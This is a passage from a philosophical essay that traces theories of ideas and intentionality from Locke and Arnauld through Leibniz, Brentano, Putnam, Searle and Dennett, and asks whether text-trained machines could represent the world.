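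Locke's text partly supports both interpretations. He defines an idea as whatever the mind perceives in itself, and he calls the brain the mind's "presence-room", as if the mind received ideas there. But he also treats having ideas and perceiving as the same thing. An introduction to Locke on the website Brewminate emphasises that an idea's function is to represent something else. It quotes his remark that since things themselves are not present to the understanding, something must be present as "a Sign or Representation" of them. This fits either interpretation, since a sign might be an object that the mind inspects or a state by which it perceives.

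The traditional interpretation fits Locke's own question better, because he takes it for granted that the mind perceives only ideas. The adverbialist interpretation would still leave the sceptical problem. A person can seem to see a red ball in a dream when there is none, and can still ask whether this happens all the time.

### General ideas and the words for them

Locke holds that everything that exists is particular, but most words are general. He explains how words become general by abstraction. A child's first ideas are of particular people, such as the nurse and the mother. Later the child notices that other people resemble them, and forms an idea that leaves out what is unique to each person and keeps what they share. Leaving out more gives the idea of an animal. Locke thinks only ideas and words are general, although he grants that nature makes many things alike. Some philosophers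 see a modern version of this empiricism in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples.

Locke holds that words have no natural connection with what they mean. People choose them as marks for ideas, and each speaker's words stand directly only for that speaker's own ideas. A child who has noticed only the bright yellow of gold will call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who knows more about gold uses the word for a heavy, yellow body that melts. Neither can use the word for an idea they do not have. Speakers commonly suppose that their words also stand for things themselves, which Locke considers a misuse of words.

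This makes it hard to say what the child has got wrong. If the child uses "gold" to mean only a bright yellow, the peacock's tail is gold. Locke can say that the child uses the word differently from other people, but not that the child has a false belief about the metal. Externalists about content would say that the child's word can be about the metal from the start.

### What words can and cannot teach

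Locke thinks that people learn many words before they have the ideas that go with them, so adults as well as children "speak several words no otherwise than parrots do". A listener may not notice, because familiar words call up ideas in whoever hears them. If a language model also lacks ideas, its sentences have only derived intentionality, however fluent they are. Passing Descartes's language test would not show that a machine had ideas in Locke's sense.

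Locke also thinks that no one can acquire a missing idea from words if the idea is a simple one. A definition explains one word by several others, each standing for a different idea, and a simple idea has no parts for those words to pick out. Not every word can have a definition either, since the words in each definition would need definitions of their own, without end. Locke challenges anyone who disagrees to convey the taste of a pineapple in words. Comparing it to tastes the other person already knows may help, but this only calls up those other tastes, which differ from that of the fruit. He also tells of a studious blind man who had worked hard, with the help of books and friends, to understand the names of colours. One day the man boasted that he knew what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

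Words can, however, give people complex ideas of things they have never encountered, as long as they already have the simple ideas that the description combines. A blind man can learn from words what a statue is, because touch has given him the idea of shape, but he cannot learn from them what a picture is. Someone who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what one is from a description of its shape, size, position and order of colours.

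A system trained only on text has had no experience of colour, shape or taste, so Locke's argument seems to imply that it has nothing from which to build complex ideas. He writes that words, being sounds, can produce no simple ideas by themselves except ideas of those sounds. By analogy, a language model would represent text but nothing the text is about. This extrapolates from Locke's argument, since even his blind man could hear and touch.

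The argument may not settle the matter, for two reasons. The blind man's answer is partly right, because scarlet is striking among colours somewhat as a trumpet is among sounds. A person blind from birth can also learn that scarlet is more like orange than like green. If a representation of scarlet has to capture such relations, words can convey that part of it. Locke would reply that the man still lacks the idea, which is true if the idea is the sensation itself.

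The other reason comes from Locke's own account of conformity, in which the idea of whiteness conforms to snow because snow regularly produces it, not because it resembles anything in the snow. A model's internal state might also depend regularly on white things, through the writing of people who saw them. Locke could object that this connection is not natural, because people choose what their words mean. But his argument about the pineapple concerns sensations, and it does not show that a state must involve a sensation to stand for something.

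### Matter that thinks

Locke did not share Descartes's confidence that a thinking thing must be immaterial. He writes that people have ideas of matter and of thinking, but may never discover whether a purely material thing can think by examining those ideas. God might have given some "fitly disposed" systems of matter the power to think, or he might have joined an immaterial thinking substance to them. Locke finds the first possibility not much harder to conceive than the second.

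Locke supports this by pointing out that motions in the body produce pain and ideas of colour, even though, as far as anyone can conceive, motion can produce nothing but motion. People must therefore accept that God has attached effects to matter in a way they cannot understand, so they cannot rule out that he could also give matter thought. Locke adds that an immaterial thing is also hard to conceive, since it would exist without taking up any space. He criticises people who find one view unintelligible and therefore adopt the opposite one, though it is no easier to understand. Like Arnauld, he doubts that people understand mind and body completely enough to prove that they are distinct.

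Locke was not arguing that human beings are purely material, and he says he does not mean to weaken belief in an immaterial soul. He thought that matter has no thought by its own nature and that the power to think in any created being depends on God. An engineer who arranged matter in the right way would therefore not produce thought by that arrangement alone, although on Locke's view neither would human parents. His suggestion that God could give matter the power to think removes Descartes's reason for ruling out a thinking machine in advance, but it does not provide a way to tell whether a particular machine thinks.

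### Descartes and Locke compared

The last row of the table is an inference from the two philosophers' principles.

| | Descartes | Locke |
|---|---|---|
| **Where ideas come from** | Some are innate, some seem to come from outside, and some are inventions. The mind forms even its ideas of colour and pain through a capacity of its own. | All come from sensation and reflection. The mind then combines them and abstracts from them. |
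| **What fixes their content** | An idea's content is its objective reality, which needs a cause with at least as much reality. For bodily sensations, the usual cause and its importance to health matter. | A simple idea answers to the power that regularly produces it, and ideas of primary qualities also resemble those qualities. The content of a complex idea depends on the simple ideas in it. |
| **How error arises** | People judge that an idea matches something when it does not, and obscure ideas encourage such judgements. | People combine qualities that do not occur together in nature, or suppose that ideas of colour and warmth resemble something in bodies. |
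| **Whether matter can think** | No. A thinking thing is not extended, so it is distinct from any body. | Nobody can show that it cannot. God could give matter the power to think. |
| **A system trained on text alone (inference)** | It could not think, whatever its training, because it is a material thing. The detail in its output would still need a cause, which the people who wrote the text could supply. | Being material would not rule out thought. But without senses the system would lack simple ideas of the world, so its words would not be signs of any such ideas of its own. |

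## 1683–1874: objections to ideas, and intentionality as the mark of the mental

Neither Descartes nor Locke made it clear whether an idea is something the mind perceives or the act of perceiving. The French priest Nicolas Malebranche clearly held that ideas are distinct from the human mind and exist in God, and that people perceive ideas directly and bodies only by means of them. Antoine Arnauld, who had criticised Descartes's account of the idea of cold some forty years earlier, attacked this view in *On True and False Ideas* (1683). Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, English version 2004), observed that controversies over true and false ideas were "boiling" among distinguished men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld*, Malebranche was still contributing to the quarrel in 1704, ten years after Arnauld died.

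### Arnauld: an idea is an act

Schulthess (1986), in *Antoine Arnauld et Thomas Reid, défenseurs des certitudes perceptives communes*, sets out Malebranche's reasons for positing separate ideas. The soul does not leave the body to visit the sun, so when someone looks at the sun, the soul must perceive something present to it. Bodies are extended and the soul is not, so they cannot unite in the way Malebranche thought knowledge required. And people who dream or hallucinate perceive something, although nothing outside them corresponds to it.

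The argument from hallucination is the most persuasive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Malebranche’s Theory of Ideas and Vision in God* sets out its steps. Malebranche assumes that all thought has an object, since "to think of nothing is not to think". Someone who hallucinates a pink elephant therefore perceives something. What they perceive cannot be an elephant, so it must be an idea. To extend the argument to ordinary perception, he adds that the immediate objects of perception are all of one kind, so a person looking at a real elephant must also be directly aware of an idea.

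Arnauld accepted that all thought has an object but denied that a further thing has to exist to be that object. A person who dreams of an elephant is conceiving a possible elephant, and the act of conceiving does everything Malebranche wanted a separate idea to do. Arnauld held that a single state of the mind stands in two relations. People call it a perception when they consider it in relation to the mind that has it, and an idea in relation to the thing perceived. He appealed to the rule against multiplying beings without necessity.

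Arnauld also had a good answer about distance. Malebranche admitted that the soul cannot know even its own body without an idea, although the two are united. Arnauld argued that if nearness does not make a body perceptible, distance cannot be what makes the sun imperceptible. He was less convincing when he charged that Malebranche introduced ideas to explain how people see bodies and ended by denying that they see them. Malebranche could reply that people do see bodies, but indirectly.

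Malebranche's best argument for putting ideas outside the human mind came from geometry. Nobody can find two unequal diameters in a circle, and everyone who thinks about circles discovers the same truths. A state of mind belongs to one person and soon passes, so he concluded that the idea of a circle could not be a state of any human mind. As Schulthess reads him, Arnauld could answer that reflection can separate what a mental state presents from the particular state that presents it. Malebranche had in effect turned the content of a thought into another object, but on this answer two people can share a content without both looking at a third thing, much as two copies of a book contain the same story.

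Scholars disagree about what Arnauld put in its place. *Arnauld's Theory of Perception* attributes to him an "act theory" of ideas and a direct realist account of perception, and Nadler (2015), in *Arnauld, Antoine (1612–94)*, likewise identifies Arnauld's representative ideas with perceptions. Kenneth Pearce, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that Arnauld's idea of the sun is the sun itself, as someone conceives it. If Mary loves John, the same fact makes her a lover and him beloved, although the love is a state of Mary alone. Similarly, one fact makes a person's state a perception and the sun an idea. Pearce's reading explains why Arnauld thought nothing stood between the mind and the sun, but it fits the dreamed elephant less well, because there is no elephant to be the idea.

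On either reading, a state can represent without being something the mind inspects. Arnauld's account of error is weaker. He adopted part of the reply Descartes had given him earlier, and held that the idea of cold is a clear perception of a state of one's own mind. People go wrong through judgements, formed hastily in childhood, that attribute this state to bodies. On this account, sensory ideas never misrepresent. But a judgement that there is cold in the ice is about the ice and can be false, so the account only moves the problem of misrepresentation from ideas to judgements.

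### Berkeley: an idea can resemble only an idea

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley denied the existence of matter in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). One of his main arguments relied on what scholars call the likeness principle, which Fasko and West (2024), in *Berkeley’s Doctrine of Signs*, quote as "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". Berkeley supports the principle with a dilemma about the external things that ideas supposedly copy. If people can perceive those things, then the things are ideas, because people perceive only ideas. If people cannot perceive them, it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something nobody could touch.

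Anyone who agrees with Arnauld will reject the premise that people perceive only ideas. The other half of the dilemma is strong for colours, but weaker for shapes and numbers. On Descartes's account of correspondence, two things can match in arrangement without being alike, as a musical score matches a tune. Berkeley could reply that people can check the score against the tune only because they perceive both. That reply concerns how anyone would know that ideas match matter, and does not show that they could not match.

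The likeness principle weakens only part of Locke's account. Locke said that ideas of primary qualities such as shape resemble the qualities themselves, but he never explained how something in a mind could resemble something in a body. He also held that simple ideas conform to things by corresponding to the powers that regularly produce them. The principle doesn't affect this second claim, because a cause need not resemble its effect. Berkeley had to attack it separately, by arguing that only minds can cause anything and that God could produce people's ideas without any bodies, as dreams suggest. Dreams show that ideas might have another cause, but not that they do. If only minds were causes, bodies could not produce ideas, but Locke had no reason to accept that premise.

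Resemblance also fails to determine which thing a state represents. Hamid (2015), in *Hume’s (Berkeleyan) Language of Representation*, illustrates this with the mythical twins Castor and Pollux. An idea of Castor winning a boxing match resembles Pollux just as closely, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an idea of Pollux winning. David Hume, the Scottish philosopher Hamid is discussing, held that simple ideas are faint copies of earlier, livelier perceptions. The causal part of that theory can decide between the twins, because only one was the source of the idea.

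Berkeley himself relied on a relation other than likeness. He thought that people do not see distance directly. When a tower looks small, its appearance is a sign that reaching it would take many steps. The appearance is nothing like the walk, but people have learned that the two go together. Fasko and West describe a dispute over how far he took this. Dávid Bartha doubts that Berkeley made resemblance a condition of representing, whereas Manuel Fasko argues that, for Berkeley, an imagined idea represents a sensory one only by resembling it. If Bartha is right, the likeness principle alone would not prevent an idea from being a sign of matter. Berkeley could reply that people learn a sign by experiencing it along with what it signifies, which nobody could do with matter.

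### Reid: the theory of ideas leads to scepticism

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that Berkeley and Hume had reasoned well from a bad premise, that the mind directly perceives only its own ideas. Schulthess credits him with being the first to see their work as gradually drawing out the consequences of a premise they shared with Locke. If the premise is true, the mind can be sure only of its ideas. Berkeley concluded that there is no material world, and Hume doubted even that the mind is a lasting thing. Reid was more certain that tables exist than of any philosopher's theory, so he rejected the premise. He added that people who attend carefully to their thinking never find an idea between themselves and the thing they are thinking of.

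A defender of representation can accept all this and point out that having a representation is not the same as perceiving it. A person who sees a tree may be in an internal state that represents the tree, but the person sees the tree, not that state. Schulthess argues that the content of a perception is transparent in this sense: it gives access to the thing rather than hiding it. He also thinks perception needs such content because people always grasp things from a limited perspective. A mind without that limit would face infinitely many properties and relations in taking in an object.

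This reply seems right, and Reid's own account supports it. He held that touching a table produces a sensation that does not resemble hardness but is a natural sign of it. The sensation leads the mind to conceive of something hard and to believe that it is there. That conception and belief could be mistaken, so Reid kept internal states that represent, while rejecting the view that people perceive them. He found it hard to decide whether Arnauld accepted the theory of ideas, and finally counted him among those who did. Schulthess suggests that Arnauld's position, which keeps ideas but identifies them with states of the mind, may be the more consistent of the two.

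The reply does not refute the sceptic, any more than the adverbialist reading of Locke does, and Reid had to appeal to the reliability of the faculties that God gave people. But scepticism is then a problem for everyone, and no reason to deny that there are internal representations. (Twentieth-century researchers who wanted to do without representations argued mainly that intelligent behaviour does not need them.)

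### Leibniz: walking through the mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, gave the best-known early argument that no machine could perceive. In the *Monadology*, written in 1714, he asks the reader to imagine a machine whose structure lets it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk inside as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

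The argument assumes that if the parts did explain perception, a visitor could tell by looking at them. This is doubtful, because inspecting each part of a system is a poor way to find out what the parts do together. Leibniz had designed a calculating machine that multiplied using gears. A visitor to an enlarged version would see wheels turning, but no single wheel multiplying. Yet the wheels do explain how the machine multiplies, as the visitor would realise on learning which positions stand for which digits.

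Leibniz could answer that the positions stand for digits only because people read them that way, whereas perception does not depend on a reader. This is a better objection than the mill, but it rests on the distinction between derived and original intentionality. The visitor's walk does not show that a machine could have only the derived kind. Leibniz also thought of a perception as many things represented in a single subject, and a mill is a collection of parts. Descartes had made a similar point about the mind's indivisibility. This reasoning assumes that a unified state cannot belong to something made of parts, which is close to what the mill argument was meant to prove.

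Leibniz's mill argument can also be applied to a language model, since someone who reads through its weights will find only numbers. Leibniz accepted that the argument applied to brains as well, where someone looking cell by cell would find only cells. He believed that a person's perceptions belong to an immaterial soul. People who believe that brains perceive therefore cannot use the argument to show that computers don't.

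### Expression without likeness

Leibniz also developed a notion of representation that a machine could satisfy. In a letter to Arnauld in 1687, he wrote that one thing expresses another when there is a constant and regular relation between what can be said of the one and of the other. A perspective drawing expresses a building in this sense. In an earlier note, he wrote that a model expresses a machine, and that an equation can express a circle although it does not look like one.

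For example, if a lamp casts the shadow of a circular hoop onto a sloping board, the shadow may be an ellipse. Each point on the hoop casts its shadow at one point on the ellipse, and a fixed rule gives the position of each from that of the other. A line that touches the hoop at one point casts a shadow that touches the ellipse at one point. Someone who knows the rule can therefore draw conclusions about the hoop from its shadow, even though their shapes differ.

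In his reply to Locke's *Essay*, finished around 1704, Leibniz used this notion of expression to reject the claim that ideas of colour and pain bear no resemblance to their causes. He granted that the pain of a pinprick is not like the pin, but held that it may correspond in an orderly way to the motions the pin causes in the body. Expression also avoids Berkeley's likeness principle, because it requires a match between relations rather than qualities. Modern theories of structural correspondence have a similar basis.

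But expression is too common to count as representation. Leibniz held that every effect expresses its cause, so tree rings express the weather of past years. He treated perception and thought as special kinds of expression, so he could hold that a mill expresses many things but perceives nothing. Expression also doesn't allow for error. If the lamp moves, the hoop's elliptical shadow changes shape, and a new rule relates it to the hoop. The shadow can be wrong only if someone has decided which rule it should follow.

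### Brentano: the mark of the mental

The Austrian-based philosopher Franz Brentano revived a medieval term for aboutness in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). To distinguish mental phenomena from physical ones, he proposed that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object, and he claimed that no physical phenomenon has anything like this feature. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. He called this the "intentional inexistence" of an object. The phrase is misleading because "inexistence" here means existence in the mind, not nonexistence, though the object need not exist outside the mind.

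The claim that all mental phenomena have intentionality is open to dispute. Malebranche thought that sensations of pain and colour represent nothing, and Reid held that a sensation has no object distinct from the sensing of it. Brentano replied that even in cases like pain, a person senses something, such as a quality that seems to be in the foot. Anxiety about nothing in particular is harder to reconcile with the claim. Even if some mental states are not about anything, beliefs and desires are, and they are enough to raise the problem.

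His other claim is easily misread, because by physical phenomena Brentano meant such things as a colour someone sees or a chord someone hears. A patch of red is plausibly not about anything, but it does not immediately follow that no arrangement of brain cells is about anything. Later philosophers took the thesis to cover everything that physics describes. On that reading, maps and sentences look like exceptions. One can set them aside because their intentionality is derived, but the aboutness of people's own thoughts still has to be explained.

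### The puzzle for a physical account of mind

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet lay beyond it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he used similar reasoning about Mercury to infer a planet nearer the sun, which became known as Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, but astronomers were still searching for it when Brentano's book appeared.

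Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan were as definite as his thoughts about Neptune. Neptune's pull on Uranus had helped cause the observations he reasoned from, whereas Vulcan did not exist and so had never affected anything. If thinking about a planet were simply a physical relation to that planet, nobody could have thought about Vulcan.

One way to explain thought about something that does not exist is to say that it is built from parts, as Locke's complex ideas are built from simple ones. Le Verrier had encountered planets, the sun and Mercury, and could combine ideas of them into the idea of a planet between Mercury and the sun, though no such planet exists. This explains how people can think about many things that do not exist, but not how the simplest parts can be wrong, as when a horse in poor light causes the state that stands for dogs. Brentano later decided that having an object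 is not strictly a relation, only something like one. This describes the difficulty but does not explain how a physical thing could have such a feature.

The puzzle therefore comes from three claims that many people find plausible but that cannot all be true: thoughts are about things in their own right, nothing purely physical is about anything in its own right, and thinkers are purely physical. Descartes would reject the third. Someone else might reject the first, holding that talk of what people think about is only a useful way of describing them. The remaining option is to reject the second by showing how a physical state could be about something and could be wrong about it. Whichever option one takes, Brentano's thesis gives no reason to treat computers differently from brains, because if being physical prevents a computer's states from being about anything, it does the same for a brain's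 states.

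## 1943–1990: symbol-processing machines and the argument that their meaning comes from people

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed a way for a purely physical system to represent the world. Machines already did something similar when they predicted the tides or calculated where anti-aircraft gunners should aim at a moving plane. Craik suggested that brains work on the same principle, so that a person who thinks about a bridge is running a model of one.

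### Craik: a small-scale model in the head

Craik divided prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into outside events, for instance by building a bridge from a finished design. An engineer can therefore learn whether the bridge will bear a train before building it.

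Lord Kelvin's tide predictor goes through the same steps. The height of the tide at a port is close to a sum of regular oscillations, which come from the motions of the moon and sun:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h₀ is the average level, and each later term has its own size (A), speed (ω) and starting point (φ). In the machine, one pulley moves up and down for each oscillation, and a wire running over all the pulleys adds their movements. An operator adjusts the pulleys for a port, turns the handle and reads the predicted water level for a future date.

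Craik said that the pulleys, though they look nothing like the sea, have a similar "relation-structure", meaning that they work in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter. Descartes's compass and Leibniz's notion of expression had also relied on matching relations. Craik added that such a match is useful because a working model can produce a result before the event it predicts happens. An animal with a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions could therefore try out several actions in the model and avoid a danger it had not yet met.

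But a shared relation-structure does not determine what a model is about. If an operator sets the tide predictor for Liverpool and someone reads it in Dover, the prediction is right if it is about Liverpool and wrong if it is about Dover, and the pulleys do not determine which port it is about. Craik defined a model as working like its original "in the aspects under consideration", which seems to require someone to consider them. He also found parallel processes throughout nature. A pool empties in much the same way as electric charge leaves a cat's fur, but neither represents the other.

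Craik came closest to a standard that doesn't depend on an operator when he discussed natural selection. Animals survive if their nerve impulses lead to activity that preserves them, so the models in their brains have a function. He did not use this idea to explain error, though some later theories of content did.

### Newell and Simon: what a symbol designates

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, American pioneers of artificial intelligence, thought that computer science had discovered what symbols are. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they define a physical symbol system as a machine that joins physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures, called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. It must be able to build any expression, keep each one until something changes it, and hold a practically unlimited number of them.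 General-purpose computers come close to meeting this definition.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis states that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Anything with general intelligence would turn out to be a physical symbol system, and any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to be intelligent. They offered this as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease. Their evidence was that programs could play chess and solve problems, and that similar programs modelled what people said when they talked through problems aloud.

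Newell and Simon held that an expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The idea came from list processing, a programming method from 1956 in which one place in a computer's memory can hold the address of another. Logicians had earlier treated logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and the tape of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, held only strings of zeroes and ones, whereas an address refers to a place in memory. Newell and Simon recalled colleagues who asked which list finally held the data, and who found it strange that the symbols designated only other symbol structures.

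Suppose a program stores a record for Paris. The record's address designates the record, because the program can use the address to read or change the record. But the program cannot affect Paris, and if the city's population doubled, the program's answers would stay the same until somebody typed in the new figure. The definition explains how the program gets from the address to the record much better than it explains how either could be about a city.

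Designation also does not explain error. If a faulty address leads to the record for Lyon, then by definition it designates the record for Lyon, and only the programmer's intention makes that a mistake. No expression could designate Vulcan, the planet that Le Verrier wrongly inferred, because no system can affect or depend on a planet that does not exist.

### Fodor: computation has access only to form

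The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a theory of computation could not be expected to explain aboutness. His paper *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland included in *Mind Design*, starts from modern representationalism. The computational theory of mind adds what Fodor called the formality condition, which is that mental processes respond only to the form of representations (roughly, their shape) and never to their meaning, reference or truth.

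Fodor described a machine that answers questions about baseball. When asked which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, it types that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer may read this as a statement about Roberts, but that reading makes no difference to any step of the computation. Fodor concluded that the machine had not referred to Roberts. The formality condition alone does not support this conclusion, because Fodor thought that his own mental processes also met the condition and that he could still think about Roberts. He supposed that he could do so because of some causal relation between himself and Roberts. He and the machine would then differ in how each is connected to the world.

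Another of Fodor's examples shows the link with Descartes. Terry Winograd wrote a program that arranged imaginary blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something close to English. Winograd had set the computer's memory to the states it would have been in if the blocks had been real. Fodor described the program as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Its computations would have been the same if real sensors had supplied the symbols, or if a Cartesian demon had typed them in.

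Fodor saw the formality condition as a version of Descartes's claim that a mind could be in the same states whatever the world outside were like. He did not rely, as Descartes may have, on the mind being immaterial or on the assumption that two states are the same whenever a thinker cannot tell them apart by introspection. To count as the same, the states only had to involve representations of the same form.

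He defended the condition mainly by arguing that it helps to explain behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Someone who knows that Oedipus thought of her as "Jocasta" will expect him to court her, but someone who knows only that he wanted to marry the woman who was in fact his mother can't predict much. If Oedipus had two representations of her that differed in form, they could have had different effects. This is a good reason for psychologists to classify thoughts by how they present things. They may need to classify them in other ways too, because explaining why people who reach for a cup usually end up holding one involves mentioning the cup.

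Fodor granted that a science of how thoughts connect to things was possible in principle, but he doubted that anyone would ever produce it. He thought its laws would have to describe those things in scientific terms, such as "sodium chloride" for salt. On his view, psychologists would therefore have to wait for all the other sciences to finish. This seems too pessimistic, since zoologists have learned a great deal about how frogs detect prey without a complete chemistry of flies.

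### Putnam: Twin Earth

Fodor took the phrase "methodological solipsism" from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had meant it as a criticism. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) applied it to the assumption that no psychological state, strictly speaking, requires anything to exist except the person in it. He found the assumption fairly explicit in Descartes. The assumption excludes jealousy in the ordinary sense, because one person can be jealous of another only if the other exists. Putnam called states that satisfy the assumption narrow and all others wide.

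He then described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid whose long chemical formula he abbreviated as XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same feelings and say the same things to themselves, so they are in the same narrow state. But when Oscar₁ says "water" he is talking about H₂O, and when Oscar₂ says it he is talking about XYZ. Putnam argued that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff speakers have been calling "water", and that it may take centuries of research to find out what that is. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

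One objection is that the two men could not be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam's everyday example avoids this difficulty. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet when he said "elm" he talked about elms, just as other speakers do. Locke's child could likewise use "gold" for the metal, because other people know more about it.

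Another objection is that both planets have water, but of two different kinds. Fodor thought this might be right. Putnam wrote in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that how he would treat the Twin Earth word depends on why he is translating it, but that a dictionary should count the difference in what the word applies to as a difference in meaning.

Fodor could accept that the twins refer to different liquids. He wanted psychology to explain why they would still behave alike. His view and Putnam's can therefore be combined. If computation depends only on form, and form does not determine reference, then a program does not determine what its symbols refer to, and studying the program alone will not reveal what a computer's states are about.

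### A conversation partner without senses

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined a machine that could converse in fluent English about the apples, cows and fields of New England, but had no sense organs and so could not recognise an apple in front of it. If an engineer connected two of these machines, they would keep talking about apples even if everything else in the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their words refer to nothing, and only seem to refer because people who overhear them know what those words mean in English.

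The argument relies on the principle that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls this the causal constraint. The machine has some connection to apples, since its programmers have seen them. Putnam thought this connection was too weak, because the machine would talk in exactly the same way if apples no longer existed.

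This is hard to reconcile with what Putnam had said about elms. He could not have recognised an elm either, and he would have gone on talking about elms if they had all died without his hearing of it. If he could rely on other speakers to connect his word to the trees, it is not obvious why the machine couldn't. He could answer that he had seen plenty of trees and could have asked a botanist to show him an elm, whereas the machine has no such contact with anything. His argument then needs the premise that a speaker must perceive at least some of what it talks about, which writers on language models have disputed.

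### Searle: the Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle argued that no program could be enough for understanding. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts this with weak AI, which holds only that programs are useful for studying the mind.

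Searle discussed programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Searle thought his argument also applied to Winograd's program and to any other simulation of the mind on a Turing machine.

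He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that people hand in, and they identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside are handing in stories and questions. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. His argument can be set out in four steps:

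1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives anything that runs it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Whatever that program is, a person who knows no Chinese could run it by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. So strong AI is false, and a computer does not understand Chinese merely because it runs the right program.

Searle believed that machines can think, since brains are machines that think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he took it to be an empirical fact that processes in the brain produce intentionality. If running a program is not enough to produce it, the brain must do so in some other way, and anything else that produced intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

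### Three replies

According to the systems reply, the person in the room is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the paper, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

A defender of the reply can say that the memorised program would be something like a second mind in the same head. It gives a sensible answer when asked in Chinese about the hamburger, while Searle, asked in English what the conversation was about, has no idea. Searle found the idea of a second mind absurd, but his argument works only if there isn't one, and he inferred that there wasn't from the fact that the person running the program understood no Chinese. Leibniz had reasoned similarly when he looked for a perception among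 the parts of a mill. The reply shows that the thought experiment leaves open whether the system understands anything.

The robot reply puts the room inside a robot. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, some symbols now come from a television camera, and some that Searle hands out move the robot's arms and legs. Searle answered that he would still be following rules about symbols. He also pointed out that the reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program.

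He was right about that, but someone who wants to know whether machines can represent things may be glad to give up strong AI as he defined it. Fodor made a similar point in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that a program is not enough, but thought Searle had shown only that a connection passing through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind. Other kinds might still be enough.

In the brain simulator reply, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading and answering the questions. Searle responded by imagining a man who follows instructions to open and close valves in a network of water pipes laid out like the speaker's neurons. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce intentionality. He often said that a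 simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation gives the right answer, and Searle did not say which powers of the brain matter or why understanding is more like a storm than a calculation.

Only the robot reply concerns the link between symbols and the world. The systems and brain simulator replies concern what kind of thing could understand, which Searle treats largely as a question about consciousness. His evidence is always that the man in the room is not aware of understanding Chinese. That is relevant to conscious understanding, but it does not rule out that some state of the system stands for hamburgers, since people are unaware of most of what goes on in their own brains.

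### Dennett: people and the coin machine

Searle's position requires a firm distinction between people, who have original intentionality, and computers, which have only the derived kind. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988, first published in 1987), Daniel Dennett argued that no such distinction exists. He started from the coin detector, for which what counts as an error changes when its owners move it from the United States to Panama, and asked whether people are any different.

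Suppose that Twin Earth has no horses but has another species that looks just like them, and that someone carries Jones there in his sleep. When he sees one of the animals and thinks "there's a horse", he seems to be mistaken. If he stays for many years and learns to ride and breed them, it becomes increasingly natural to say that his thought is about the local animals and is true. Nothing in his head need mark the day when one thought replaced the other. Dennett concluded that for part of that time there is no fact about which animal Jones's thought concerns, just as there may be none about the coin detector while its use is changing. Fodor and Searle thought that for a person there must always be such a fact, but it is hard to say what it would consist of.

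Dennett's other main example is about where purposes come from. Someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century has their body put into hibernation inside a robot. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years in conditions nobody can foresee, so its designers enable it to form its own plans. On Searle's view, its states would have only derived intentionality, because everything it does serves a purpose somebody else gave it. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. If serving a purpose from elsewhere prevents the robot's states from being about anything in their own right, it does the same for human thoughts.

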